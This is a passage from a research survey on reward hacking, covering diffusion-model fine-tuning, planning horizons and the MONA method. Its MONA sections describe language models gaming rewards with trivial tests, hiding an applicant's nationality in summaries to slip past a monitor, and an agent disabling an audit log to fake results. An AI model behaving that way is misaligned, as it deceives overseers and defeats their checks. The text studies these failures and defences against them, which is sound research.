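The findings do not strictly contradict each other, because one is about the variety of the pictures and the other is about the proxy reward. A model that draws the same picture for every prompt might score very well or very badly. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the collapse to excessive maximization of the reward, but they do not report the collapsed model's reward. Unstable training could also have damaged the generator without the model learning to exploit the reward. In that case, truncation helped by making the optimizer more stable, and a lower learning rate or clipping might have had the same effect.

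The training settings make this explanation plausible. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate in DRaFT's HPSv2 runs, and don't mention gradient clipping, which Clark and colleagues used in every experiment. Both groups used versions of the Adam optimizer, which scales each step by the size of recent gradients, so consistently large gradients don't lead to larger steps. But a sudden spike can still produce a step several times the usual size in the direction of the spike.

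The choice of reward may also matter. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so its highest-rated picture is the same for every prompt, and a model that fully maximizes its score should ignore what the user asked for. HPSv2 does take the prompt into account. Prabhudesai and colleagues do not specify which reward they were using when full backpropagation collapsed. They warn that pushing the aesthetic score too high makes pictures stop matching their prompts, and they ended training on that reward at the seventh epoch, so they did not rely on random truncation alone where the risk was greatest.

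These differences could explain why full backpropagation collapsed in one project but learned slowly in the other. They do not clearly explain why a depth of 10 beat a depth of 1 for *AlignProp* but not for DRaFT. An experiment that varied the depth, learning rate and clipping threshold together on one reward would help settle this.

### Collapse as the optimum

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that a loss of variety follows from the training objective itself. For a given prompt $c$, let $p(x\mid c)$ be the probability that the model draws picture $x$, and let $r(x,c)$ be the picture's reward. An average cannot exceed the largest value that enters it, so

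$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}\,[r(x,c)]\ \le\ \max_x r(x,c).$$

The two sides are equal only if the model gives all its probability to pictures with the highest reward. If only one picture has that reward, the best model draws it every time. A KL penalty changes this optimum because the penalized model keeps some probability on every picture the original model could draw.

Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to refer to the loss of variety, and conclude that deficiencies in the reward do not cause it. Clark and colleagues had held that hacking exposes gaps between the reward and what people want. The two groups disagree partly about what the term means. Under this objective, even a reward that scored each picture perfectly would lead to a collapse in variety, but the average quality of the pictures would be as high as possible. True reward falls only if the proxy scores pictures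 wrongly or if people also want variety across pictures, which no score for a single picture can measure. Both problems are common in practice, since overoptimized generators tend to produce oversaturated textures as well as repetition.

The proof does not involve the truncation depth. Changing how the gradient is computed doesn't change the optimal distribution, although a biased gradient may keep training from reaching it. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, at rates of up to 95%, hoping that a less predictable reward would be harder to exploit, but the generator still collapsed. The same argument explains this failure because, as Jena and colleagues point out, averaging over the random switches defines another reward, which has its own best picture.

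Clark and colleagues also tried changing the objective by adding a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch. Variety increased when this reward had a large enough weight, but the pictures became overly stylized and their aesthetic scores fell.

### Comparing methods at equal proxy reward

To show that truncation protects true reward, one would have to train models at several backpropagation depths until they all reached the same proxy reward, then compare their images on human ratings and diversity. Neither the DRaFT nor the AlignProp experiments compare depths at equal proxy reward.

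A table of results in a newer paper comes close by coincidence. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, fine-tuned Flux, a flow matching model. Such a model also turns noise into a picture over many steps, but it predicts a velocity that carries the picture along a path from noise to image. One prediction can therefore approximate a long stretch of the path. If $x_u$ is the unfinished picture at time $u$, where $u=1$ is pure noise and $u=0$ is the finished picture, the jump from $u$ to an earlier noise level $w$ is

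$$x_w\approx x_u-(u-w)\,v_\theta(x_u).$$

*LeapAlign* generates an image as usual, then picks two random times and backpropagates through only two jumps, from the first time to the second and from the second to the finished image. Memory use stays constant, and the gradient can reach any step, including the early ones. The term that links the two jumps tends to be large, so the method multiplies it by 0.3.

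Liang, Yang and colleagues compared *LeapAlign* with three other methods after training on HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2. DRaFT-LV is a form of DRaFT that trains only the last step and reduces noise by averaging over several noisy copies of the finished picture. DRTune trains early and late steps but blocks the gradient between them. The training did not use PickScore or ImageReward, two other preference models.

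| Method | Steps trained | HPSv2.1 (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Flux | none | 0.308 | 22.8 | 1.05 |
| ReFL | one late step | 0.385 | 23.6 | 1.35 |
| DRaFT-LV | last step | 0.386 | 23.6 | 1.34 |
| DRTune | early and late, unlinked | 0.388 | 23.5 | 1.36 |
| *LeapAlign* | any two, linked | 0.409 | 23.7 | 1.51 |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DRTune ended within 1% of one another on the proxy. The other preference models also scored them almost equally and ranked them in no consistent order. Restricting training to late steps therefore gave no visible protection at this level of proxy reward. This evidence is weak, however, because learned preference models may share the proxy's mistakes and the table contains no measure of variety. *LeapAlign* raised the proxy further and also raised both other scores. These runs of 300 updates were probably too short for overoptimization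 to appear on these measures.

*LeapAlign* explicitly guards against reward hacking by no longer rewarding a picture once its score passes 0.55. Average scores reached only about 0.41, so this cap can have affected few pictures, if any.

Limiting training to late steps can block useful changes to composition along with harmful ones, even though the trained weights act at every step. Pictures from ReFL and DRaFT-LV kept much the same layout as those from the original model. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, Liang, Yang and colleagues raised the overall score from 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.71 for DRTune. *LeapAlign* did worse on this test when it drew its two times only from the later half of the process.

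### Training only the middle steps

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did compare runs at equal proxy reward in *Do Less, Achieve More*, but they varied which denoising steps to train, not the depth of backpropagation. They used policy-gradient methods, which treat each denoising step as an action and usually train every step. Their system, AdaScope, starts training once the emerging picture's match to the prompt begins to change steadily and stops when the picture's predicted reward levels off. In one set of experiments, it trained from about step 5 to step 32 on average.

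AdaScope skips the earliest steps because the picture is still mostly noise, so the final reward is a poor indicator of whether a particular step was good. It skips the last steps because the structure has settled by then, and further training mostly exaggerates details that happen to raise the reward. Truncated backpropagation sends its gradient through those same last steps.

Yan, Cheng and colleagues added AdaScope to four existing methods and trained each version until it reached either a PickScore of 22 or an aesthetic score of 7. At these scores, AdaScope produced more varied pictures in all eight comparisons. For DDPO, a standard policy-gradient method, the measure of variety rose from 0.58 to 0.67 at an aesthetic score of 7, and training time fell from 12.3 hours to 5.2. Measures of quality that training had not targeted improved in 16 of 24 cases, worsened in four and stayed the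 same in four.

This is better evidence of protection than any of the depth comparisons, because slower learning cannot explain a difference at equal proxy reward. It also gives some reason to suspect that a small $K$ trains the wrong part of the process. But the result may not carry over to backpropagation. Policy-gradient methods of this kind give every step the same final reward, whereas backpropagation computes how each step affected the image. Training the last steps could therefore work poorly with policy gradients but reasonably well with backpropagation.

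Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, extend the idea in *Explore or Converge?* by giving each stage of denoising its own objective. They reward the early steps for moving away from the initial noise, the middle steps for human preference and exploration, and the late steps for settling stably. They report better fidelity, more variety and richer detail than competing methods at a matched aesthetic score.

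### Deeper gradients in video models

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) directly tests how backpropagation depth affects a measure other than the proxy. It fine-tunes a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, using a frozen vision-language model as the judge. The judge answers questions about whether the video matches the prompt, looks good and obeys physics. Training adjusts the generator so that the judge is more likely to give a set of reference answers, each with a short explanation. VBench-2.0, a separate benchmark that combines many automatic evaluators calibrated on human annotations, serves as a rough stand-in for true reward.

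| Truncation depth $K$ | VBench-2.0 score | Memory per processor |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.99 | – |
| 1 | 53.16 | 56 GB |
| 2 | 54.36 | 63 GB |
| 3 | 55.05 | 69 GB |
| 4 | 55.38 | 75 GB |

Repeated runs at $K=4$ had a standard deviation of 0.26. The gain at $K=4$ is about nine times that, but the gain at $K=1$ is too small to distinguish from chance. In this experiment, the tightest truncation, $K=1$, removed nearly all the benefit of training. The range of depths is narrow because training used 25 denoising steps and the processors had 80 GB of memory. The results don't show whether a depth of 10 or 25 would cause the exploding gradients that limited DRaFT.

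The comparison also does not hold the proxy reward constant across runs. Backpropagating through more steps may have optimized the judge's answers further in the same number of updates, and a longer run with $K=1$ might have caught up. Still, the shallowest run had no advantage on an independent benchmark, and it should have had some if truncation mainly protected against a faulty reward.

The design of the reward had effects just as large. In *Diffusion-DRF*, the judge assesses physics and visual quality by comparing each generated video with a real one that has the same caption. Removing the real videos lowered the benchmark score by 2.2 points, as much as cutting $K$ from 4 to 1. Training the same generator on PickScore lowered the benchmark score below its starting value early on and halved the variety of the videos, from 58.6 to 29.5 on the benchmark's scale. With VideoAlign, a reward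 model trained on human preferences between videos, quality rose and then gradually declined. *Diffusion-DRF*, which uses a frozen judge, increased variety to 64.4.

Even with the better reward, truncation did not prevent a later collapse. *Diffusion-DRF* reached its best reported result after 1,500 updates and collapsed after about 3,000. A variant with longer explanations declined sooner. At a fixed depth of 4, it scored 54.25 after 1,000 updates, 54.85 after 2,000 and 51.89 after 3,000. True reward, as far as the benchmark measures it, therefore rose and then fell below its level at 1,000 updates. Stopping that run at 2,000 updates would have kept the gain.

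### Early stopping, KL penalties and scaled-down weights

If truncation does not prevent hacking, a developer needs some other limit. Clark and colleagues compared early stopping, a KL penalty, and scaling down the learned LoRA weights on models trained by backpropagating the HPSv2 reward through the last denoising step. The third method multiplies the LoRA weights by a constant below 1 after training, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. Scaling down the weights worked best, judged by how well the gain in HPSv2 carried over to PickScore.

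Transfer between rewards is a useful check because an exploit that raises one model's score may not raise another's. In their other results, training on PickScore with $K=1$ raised HPSv2 from 0.270 to 0.288, only 23% of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. The lower-noise method, DRaFT-LV, reached a higher HPSv2 score when trained on HPSv2 but not when trained on PickScore. But HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of the same image-text network, so they may share flaws, and an exploit that raises both scores would pass this check.

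The test also put the KL penalty at a disadvantage. For diffusion models, the penalty amounts to the squared difference between the trained and original models' noise predictions, summed over the denoising steps. Clark and colleagues included only the last step in this sum. The trained weights act at all 50 steps, so the penalty missed most of the model's change. Its poor results are therefore limited evidence against KL penalties that cover the whole process.

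Jena and colleagues offer a theoretical account of scaling. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the weights after training has converged. Suppose that the loss near this point is a bowl with curvature matrix $H$. Adding the penalty $a\,(\theta-\theta_0)^\top H(\theta-\theta_0)$ to the loss moves its minimum to

$$\theta=\theta_0+\frac{\Delta}{1+a}.$$

Clark and colleagues multiplied the learned change by 0.75 for one of their final models, which corresponds to $a=1/3$. The penalty is strongest where the reward is most sensitive to the weights, so unlike early stopping, scaling shrinks the change by the same fraction in every direction.

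In the earlier example with two parameters, early stopping could capture nearly all of the possible gain in true reward when the proxy's error lay in the weak direction, but it lowered true reward when the error lay in the strong one. If the developer instead trains to convergence and keeps a fraction $q$ of the change, the gain is $2q(1-q)$ of the maximum in both cases, so halving the change gives half the maximum gain. Scaling is therefore a hedge for a developer who does not know where the proxy is wrong, which may be one reason it did well in Clark and colleagues' test. Real fine-tuning may not converge or have a bowl-shaped loss, so the calculation is only suggestive.

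Scaling is also easy to adjust, because a developer can try many factors after a single run. A KL penalty needs a new run for every weight, and a weight that works well for one model can be bad for another. When Jena and colleagues trained on PickScore, Stable Diffusion XL produced high-quality pictures at a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 hours of processor time. Jena and colleagues also argue that both remedies restrain the wrong steps. Early steps determine which kind of picture appears, so protecting variety requires strong restraint early and weaker restraint later. Their own method follows the original model at the start of denoising and gradually shifts to the fine-tuned one.

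*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that a KL penalty mostly delays reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The penalty slowed the growth of the proxy reward, but once runs with and without it had reached similar rewards, their images showed similar kinds of hacking. Although the comparison is qualitative, it holds the proxy reward roughly equal and agrees with what Gao and colleagues found in language models, where a KL penalty acted much like early stopping.

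In the same study, a model trained only on GenEval learned to draw the requested objects correctly but simplified or omitted the background. Adding a human-preference reward restored richer scenes and delayed the shortcuts. The larger of the two generators scored 0.92 on GenEval after 300 iterations with three rewards, compared with 0.98 when it trained on GenEval alone. The model could still come to rely on shortcuts in long enough runs, so Liang, Zhang and Yang recommend early stopping.

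## Does a shorter planning or reward horizon prevent exploitation?

A shorter horizon can prevent an exploit that takes several steps to produce reward. It changes what the agent is trying to maximize, so its effect persists as training continues, unlike that of early stopping. However, much of the research on short horizons concerns agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. These agents may have a correct reward and still go wrong because they mispredict the consequences of their actions.

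### Planning with an inaccurate model

Suppose an agent estimates from data how its actions change the environment, then follows the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) studies how far ahead such an agent should plan. Its designer cares about rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the agent may plan with a smaller factor $\gamma$. The planning loss is the gap in value between the best possible policy and the agent's policy, measured in the real environment with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ at the starting state where the gap is largest.

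Jiang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and has seen $n$ outcomes of every action in every state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the planning loss is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}},$$

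where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The left-hand term is the cost of neglecting later rewards, and it grows as $\gamma$ shrinks. The right-hand term is the cost of estimation errors, and it grows with $\gamma$.

Part of that growth comes from $\Pi_\gamma$, the set of policies that could be optimal in some environment with the given rewards. With $\gamma=0$ and no ties, the set contains only the policy that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Errors in predicting what happens next don't affect this policy because it considers only immediate reward. As $\gamma$ rises, the set grows until it contains nearly every policy, and the agent has more ways to fit its plan to chance patterns in the data. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in a model with too many parameters.

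The trade-off is easier to see in terms of the effective horizon $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\varepsilon$ stands for the square root, the bound is $R_{\max}$ times

$$H_{\text{eval}}-H+2\varepsilon H^2.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is treated as constant as $H$ varies, the bound is smallest at $H=1/(4\varepsilon)$. A hundredfold increase in data divides $\varepsilon$ by ten, so the best horizon becomes ten times longer. In an environment with 10 states, two actions and $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$, the best horizon is about 3 steps with 1,000 observations of each action in each state and about 30 steps with 100,000. These figures allow for every possible policy and a 5% chance that the bound fails. The bound explains why an intermediate horizon is best, but even with 100,000 observations it permits a loss of 85 out of a possible 100, which makes it too loose for choosing a horizon.

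In experiments, the best horizon was indeed intermediate. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size and gave the agent 5 to 50 random trajectories of ten steps each. The best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, and rose with the amount of data. They found the same pattern with a search algorithm that had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. Its best search depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

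A developer can choose the horizon by cross-validation, planning with a model fitted to one part of the data and evaluating the plan with a model fitted to the rest. In the random environments, cross-validation came close to the best fixed discount factor at every dataset size, although small validation sets can bias it towards shortsighted policies. The method passes the access test because estimation errors differ from one part of the data to another. A wrong reward function would be equally wrong in both parts, so cross-validation would not reveal it.

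### Short rollouts from real states

Lowering the discount factor makes an agent ignore distant rewards. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) shorten only the simulation. Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), uses a learned model to simulate $L$ steps from each of many states the agent has visited in the real environment, and adds these steps to the training data. The policy and a value function both learn from these steps. The value function estimates all the reward still to come, so the credit horizon stays long even with $L=1$.

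Janner and colleagues bound how far the policy's real return can fall short of its return in these branched simulations. After combining two of their terms, the shortfall is at most

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{L}\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{L\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between the current policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error per step on the states that the current policy visits. Long rollouts reduce the error from starting in states that an older policy chose, but they accumulate more model error. Adding one step to a rollout of length $L$ lowers the bound as long as

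$$\gamma^L\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_m.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the best simulation length is 69 steps if the model error is half as large as the policy change, and 11 steps if it is 90% as large. If the model error is larger than the policy change, the bound is lowest with no simulation.

An earlier version of the bound always led to that last answer because it used a pessimistic estimate of the model's error on the current policy's states, the error on the old data plus $2\epsilon_\pi$. Since this estimate exceeds $\epsilon_\pi$, adding a step can never help. Janner and colleagues justify the less pessimistic version by measuring how models behave as a policy changes. Models trained on more data lost accuracy more slowly, so the earlier estimate overstated their errors.

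The revised bound is still too loose to serve as a guarantee in most cases. With $\epsilon_\pi=0.1$, $\epsilon_m=0.05$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, it allows a shortfall of about 1,690 at the best length, even though no policy can earn more than 100.

Janner and colleagues tested different rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps. The best schedule increased the rollout length from 1 to 15 during training, but a fixed length of 1 gave much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough to simulate 200 steps, yet rollouts of that length produced worse policies than shorter ones. At 500 steps, the simulations were too inaccurate for effective learning.

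They also looked for signs that the policy was exploiting the model's errors, which should make it do much better in simulation than in reality. On Hopper, the simulated and real returns were closely correlated, and across the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. Short rollouts, combined with several models trained on different samples of the data, seem to have been enough to prevent this exploitation. These measures don't similarly protect against a wrong reward, because the value function still adds up that reward over the whole task.

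### When longer rollouts work better

The value function that makes short rollouts possible can have errors of its own. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, study agents that learn from a fixed dataset and cannot test their estimates in the real environment. Their agent's estimate of an action's value after $L$ simulated steps is

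$$\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}\gamma^j\hat r_j+\gamma^L\hat Q,$$

where $\hat r_j$ is a simulated reward and $\hat Q$ is the value function's estimate of everything later. The policy favours actions with high estimates, so it tends to select those that the value function overrates, and the inflated numbers feed into the next round of estimates.

A longer rollout gives less weight to the value estimate $\hat Q$. If $\hat Q$ is too high by 50 and $\gamma=0.99$, it adds an error of 47.5 to the estimated return after a 5-step rollout, but only 3.8 after 256 steps. Ni and colleagues' agent usually simulates between 64 and 512 steps. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values, so in this case a shorter rollout made exploitation worse.

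Most methods for fixed datasets avoid this by penalizing unfamiliar actions. Ni and colleagues deliberately don't, so short rollouts may still be sensible where such penalties are used. Their method instead limits simulator errors by ending a rollout when several learned models' predictions of the next step differ too much. This allows long rollouts where data are plentiful and short ones where they are sparse. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven.

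Better simulators also lengthen the useful horizon. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models that predict one step at a time with a diffusion model that predicts a whole sequence at once. Performance on most tasks peaked at rollouts of one or two steps with the one-step models, but remained strong even at 31 steps with the diffusion model. The longer sequences brought only a marginal gain over sequences of eight. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to keep long rollouts from simpler one-step models consistent with the real environment.

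Tasks that give a reward only on completion are another reason to simulate further. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a paper on robot control, suggests that longer simulations help because they are more likely to reach a success, which gives the policy something to learn from. This works only while the simulation stays accurate. In the paper's examples, one earlier type of model began to deviate substantially at step 50, and by step 100 its predictions for the longest tasks were severely corrupted.

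A rollout can also be too short for the policy to learn anything about the future. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that short branched rollouts greatly reduce errors in predicted reward, but that a policy trained only on the reward at their starting states does not account for what follows. The best rollout length depends on whether the simulator or the value function is less reliable, so a short rollout is not always the cautious choice.

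### Discounting when the reward is wrong

If the reward itself is wrong, whether a shorter horizon prevents exploitation depends on how soon the exploit earns reward compared with the intended behaviour. Suppose honest work earns a proxy reward of 1 immediately, while an exploit earns 3 after ten steps. With discount factor $\gamma$, the agent prefers the exploit if $3\gamma^{10}>1$, so reducing $\gamma$ below about 0.90 prevents it. But if the exploit earns 1 immediately and honest work earns 2 after ten steps, the agent prefers the exploit when $\gamma$ is below about 0.93, so reducing $\gamma$ can cause exploitation.

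The finding by Karwowski and colleagues that heavier discounting goes with slightly smaller falls in true reward rests on a separate experiment. They drew random environments with 8 to 64 states, picked $\gamma$ at random between 0 and 1, and recorded how far true reward fell from its peak as optimization of the proxy increased. On a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, Karwowski and colleagues fitted the line

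$$\text{fall in true reward}\approx0.003+0.007\,\gamma.$$

The slope has a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.009, but the discount factor explained only about 1% of the variation, compared with 8% for the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

This experiment does not test whether training with a short horizon protects what people want in the long run. Karwowski and colleagues used the same discount factor to compute the true reward, so an agent that neglected an important later consequence would not have scored lower for it. The small slope may also average over cases like the two above, in which discounting has opposite effects.

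### Removing the reward for preparing an exploit

Farquhar and colleagues reduce the credit horizon to a single step and use human or automated judgement to make up for the lost foresight. They call the method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. In state $s$, training favours the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a).$$

The immediate reward $r^I$ comes from the environment. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without observing the action's results. Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded episode into single steps and train on each step as a separate episode.

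For example, suppose an agent first decides whether to switch off an audit log, and then either does its job or fakes the result. Doing the job earns a proxy reward of 1. Faking earns 3 if the log is off and 0 if it is on. The overseer mildly prefers that the log stay on.

| First action | Approval | Best reward at the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the log on | 0.5 | 1 (do the job) | 1.5 |
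| Switch the log off | 0 | 3 (fake the result) | 3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the total, so the agent switches the log off and fakes the result. The approval is the same as under MONA but too small to outweigh the later gain. Under MONA, the update for the first action uses only the approval column, so the agent learns to leave the log on. With the log on, faking earns nothing at the next step, so the agent learns to do the job.

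The overseer only has to prefer leaving the log on, and does not have to foresee the faked result or recognize it afterwards. A designer could also repair ordinary training with a heavier penalty for switching off the log, but the penalty would have to exceed the later gain, and the designer may not know how large that gain is.

The theorem on control incentives mentioned earlier formalizes this argument with a causal diagram of the agent's decision. The agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path runs from the agent's action, through that quantity, to a reward that training maximizes. With a one-step horizon, no such path extends beyond the current step.

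### Experiments with language models and a small grid

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the two with language models, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward from the second step also affected the update for the first.

One setting was the test-writing task described at the start. The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 programming problems and set aside 500 for evaluation. Another copy of the model scored ten tests per problem for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward was the share of these tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

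After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was exploiting its reward. For example, when asked to sort a list, it wrote ten copies of a test whose input was already sorted, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. It later switched to programs that returned a constant. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests.

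MONA's performance kept improving throughout training, so it did more than slow down learning. However, Farquhar and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal KL divergence, which the frontier test requires. Their setup was also somewhat artificial. The model already programmed well, so they instructed it to write incorrect solutions to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected what it explored.

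In another setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The model received 1 point for matching that decision and −1 for a mismatch, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

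Ordinary training exceeded that score without triggering the monitor, because the model learned to pass on the information in a disguised form. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced the model's performance. MONA scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

Part of this exploit worked without coordination between the two steps. Early in ordinary training, a separate, unchanged model could also use the disguised information. The trained model developed a scheme that worked best with its own decisions only later. The monitor also mattered less than the design suggests. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward and got much the same results, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality.

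The remaining setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every box it pushes in, so it can collect the reward twice by first blocking the camera's view with a box. Approval came from a simulated overseer that valued each position according to a policy with the intended behaviour.

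Here Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon one step at a time. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons increasingly led the agent to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but some intermediate horizons still gave good performance without exploitation. When blocking the camera required more boxes, longer horizons were also safe. A developer could therefore prevent exploitation by keeping the horizon shorter than the shortest exploit, but will rarely know how long that exploit is.

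When training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as learning it from scratch. The agent already used the exploit, so MONA could not have worked here by keeping the agent from discovering it. The change in what training rewards must have been responsible.

A further experiment gave no evidence on whether MONA prevents exploitation. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled into normal competitive bidding under both ordinary training and MONA, so there was no exploit for MONA to prevent.

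### Where the foresight comes from

An agent with a one-step horizon has only as much foresight as its approval signal supplies. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, the agent is optimal.

That second result also means that MONA can fail to prevent exploitation if approval is based on a faulty proxy reward from the environment. Suppose approval measures how much proxy reward the best policy for that proxy would go on to earn. That policy includes the exploit, so approval favours preparing it. In the audit-log example, switching off the log would receive an approval of 3, and MONA would reproduce the outcome of ordinary reinforcement learning despite its one-step horizon.

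Farquhar and colleagues observed a version of this in the loan task. Instead of using the overseer's judgement as approval, they had a fixed model make the loan decision from each summary and used the resulting reward. Training again produced summaries that conveyed the applicant's nationality, this time in a form that influenced the fixed model. They therefore recommend that an overseer judge whether an action seems useful, without seeing how it turns out. Some forms of approval are still risky under this rule. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice an exploit, correctly predict that it will earn a high reward, and so raise its approval.

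The recommendation conflicts with a proposal for preventing a different kind of exploit. *RLHS* (2025), which Farquhar and colleagues discuss, shows evaluators the simulated outcome of a chatbot's advice so that flattery is less likely to sway them. Knowing outcomes can help evaluators detect a single bad response, but it also gives an agent a reason to influence those outcomes through earlier steps.

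It is not yet clear how well MONA works when a model has to learn the approval signal. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the public code and examined the released PPO training results. In those results, agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while agents trained with MONA never blocked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. This confirms the reported contrast but is not an independent replication, because the figures come from the original runs.

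Heath then replaced the simulated overseer with two classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of exploitation. Approval was the first probability minus the second. The best of these agents never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

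The absence of exploitation is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has barely learned the task has probably not learned to exploit it either. The classifiers also depend on identifying exploitation in the training data, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody can do so. A harder test would train the approval model without exploitation labels for long enough to solve the task.

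### Exploits that pay at once, and plans that look pointless

A one-step horizon removes the reward for an action whose only benefit is making a later exploit possible, unless approval brings that later benefit back into the reward. Examples include blocking a camera, writing trivial tests and switching off a log.

A shorter horizon does not prevent an exploit that is rewarded at the step where it occurs. In the programming task, the model could write good tests and then a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can also still gain reward by making a useless action look promising to the overseer. The protection therefore depends heavily on what counts as one step. If a developer treats writing an entire program as a single action, one reward covers everything the model does while writing it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that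 an overseer can evaluate each one and that no single step can do unacceptable harm.

MONA removes the incentive to set up an exploit, but an agent can still learn to use one that becomes available by accident. If the audit log happens to be off already, the agent earns 3 by faking the result and 1 by doing the job, so it learns to fake. An action that earns approval for good reasons may also happen to prepare an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search, because long exploits that look harmless should be hard to find by chance. A model may also pursue exploits for reasons unrelated to its current training, such as habits acquired earlier.

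For horizons between one step and the whole task, it is unclear whether shortening the horizon helps or hurts. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a reward of 91, the highest possible, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The second step on the better path looks bad unless the agent also considers the third, so the two-step agent avoids that path. Shortening a long horizon by a few steps could therefore make behaviour worse by any standard.

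A one-step horizon also removes the reward for good plans that the overseer does not understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, and training with MONA would then have discouraged it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is unreliable, a high-scoring plan that the overseer does not understand may be either a discovery or an exploit, and MONA gives up such discoveries to avoid the exploits. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend this tradeoff for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' exploits.

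## When does a small optimization budget fail, and what works better?

A small optimization budget works only if the first part of training does more good than harm and staying close to the starting policy is safe. When either condition fails, a tighter limit reduces the damage but does not produce a good policy. Heavy-tailed reward errors, which allow large exploits at a tiny KL divergence, are only one cause of failure.

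### When true reward falls from the start

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward counted case citations, legal jargon and total words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. They prompted the model to end each response with a line stating its answer. The table covers three checkpoints from the first tenth of a 476-step run, with accuracy measured on 84 questions.

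| Step | Logged KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 0.44 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 0.33 |

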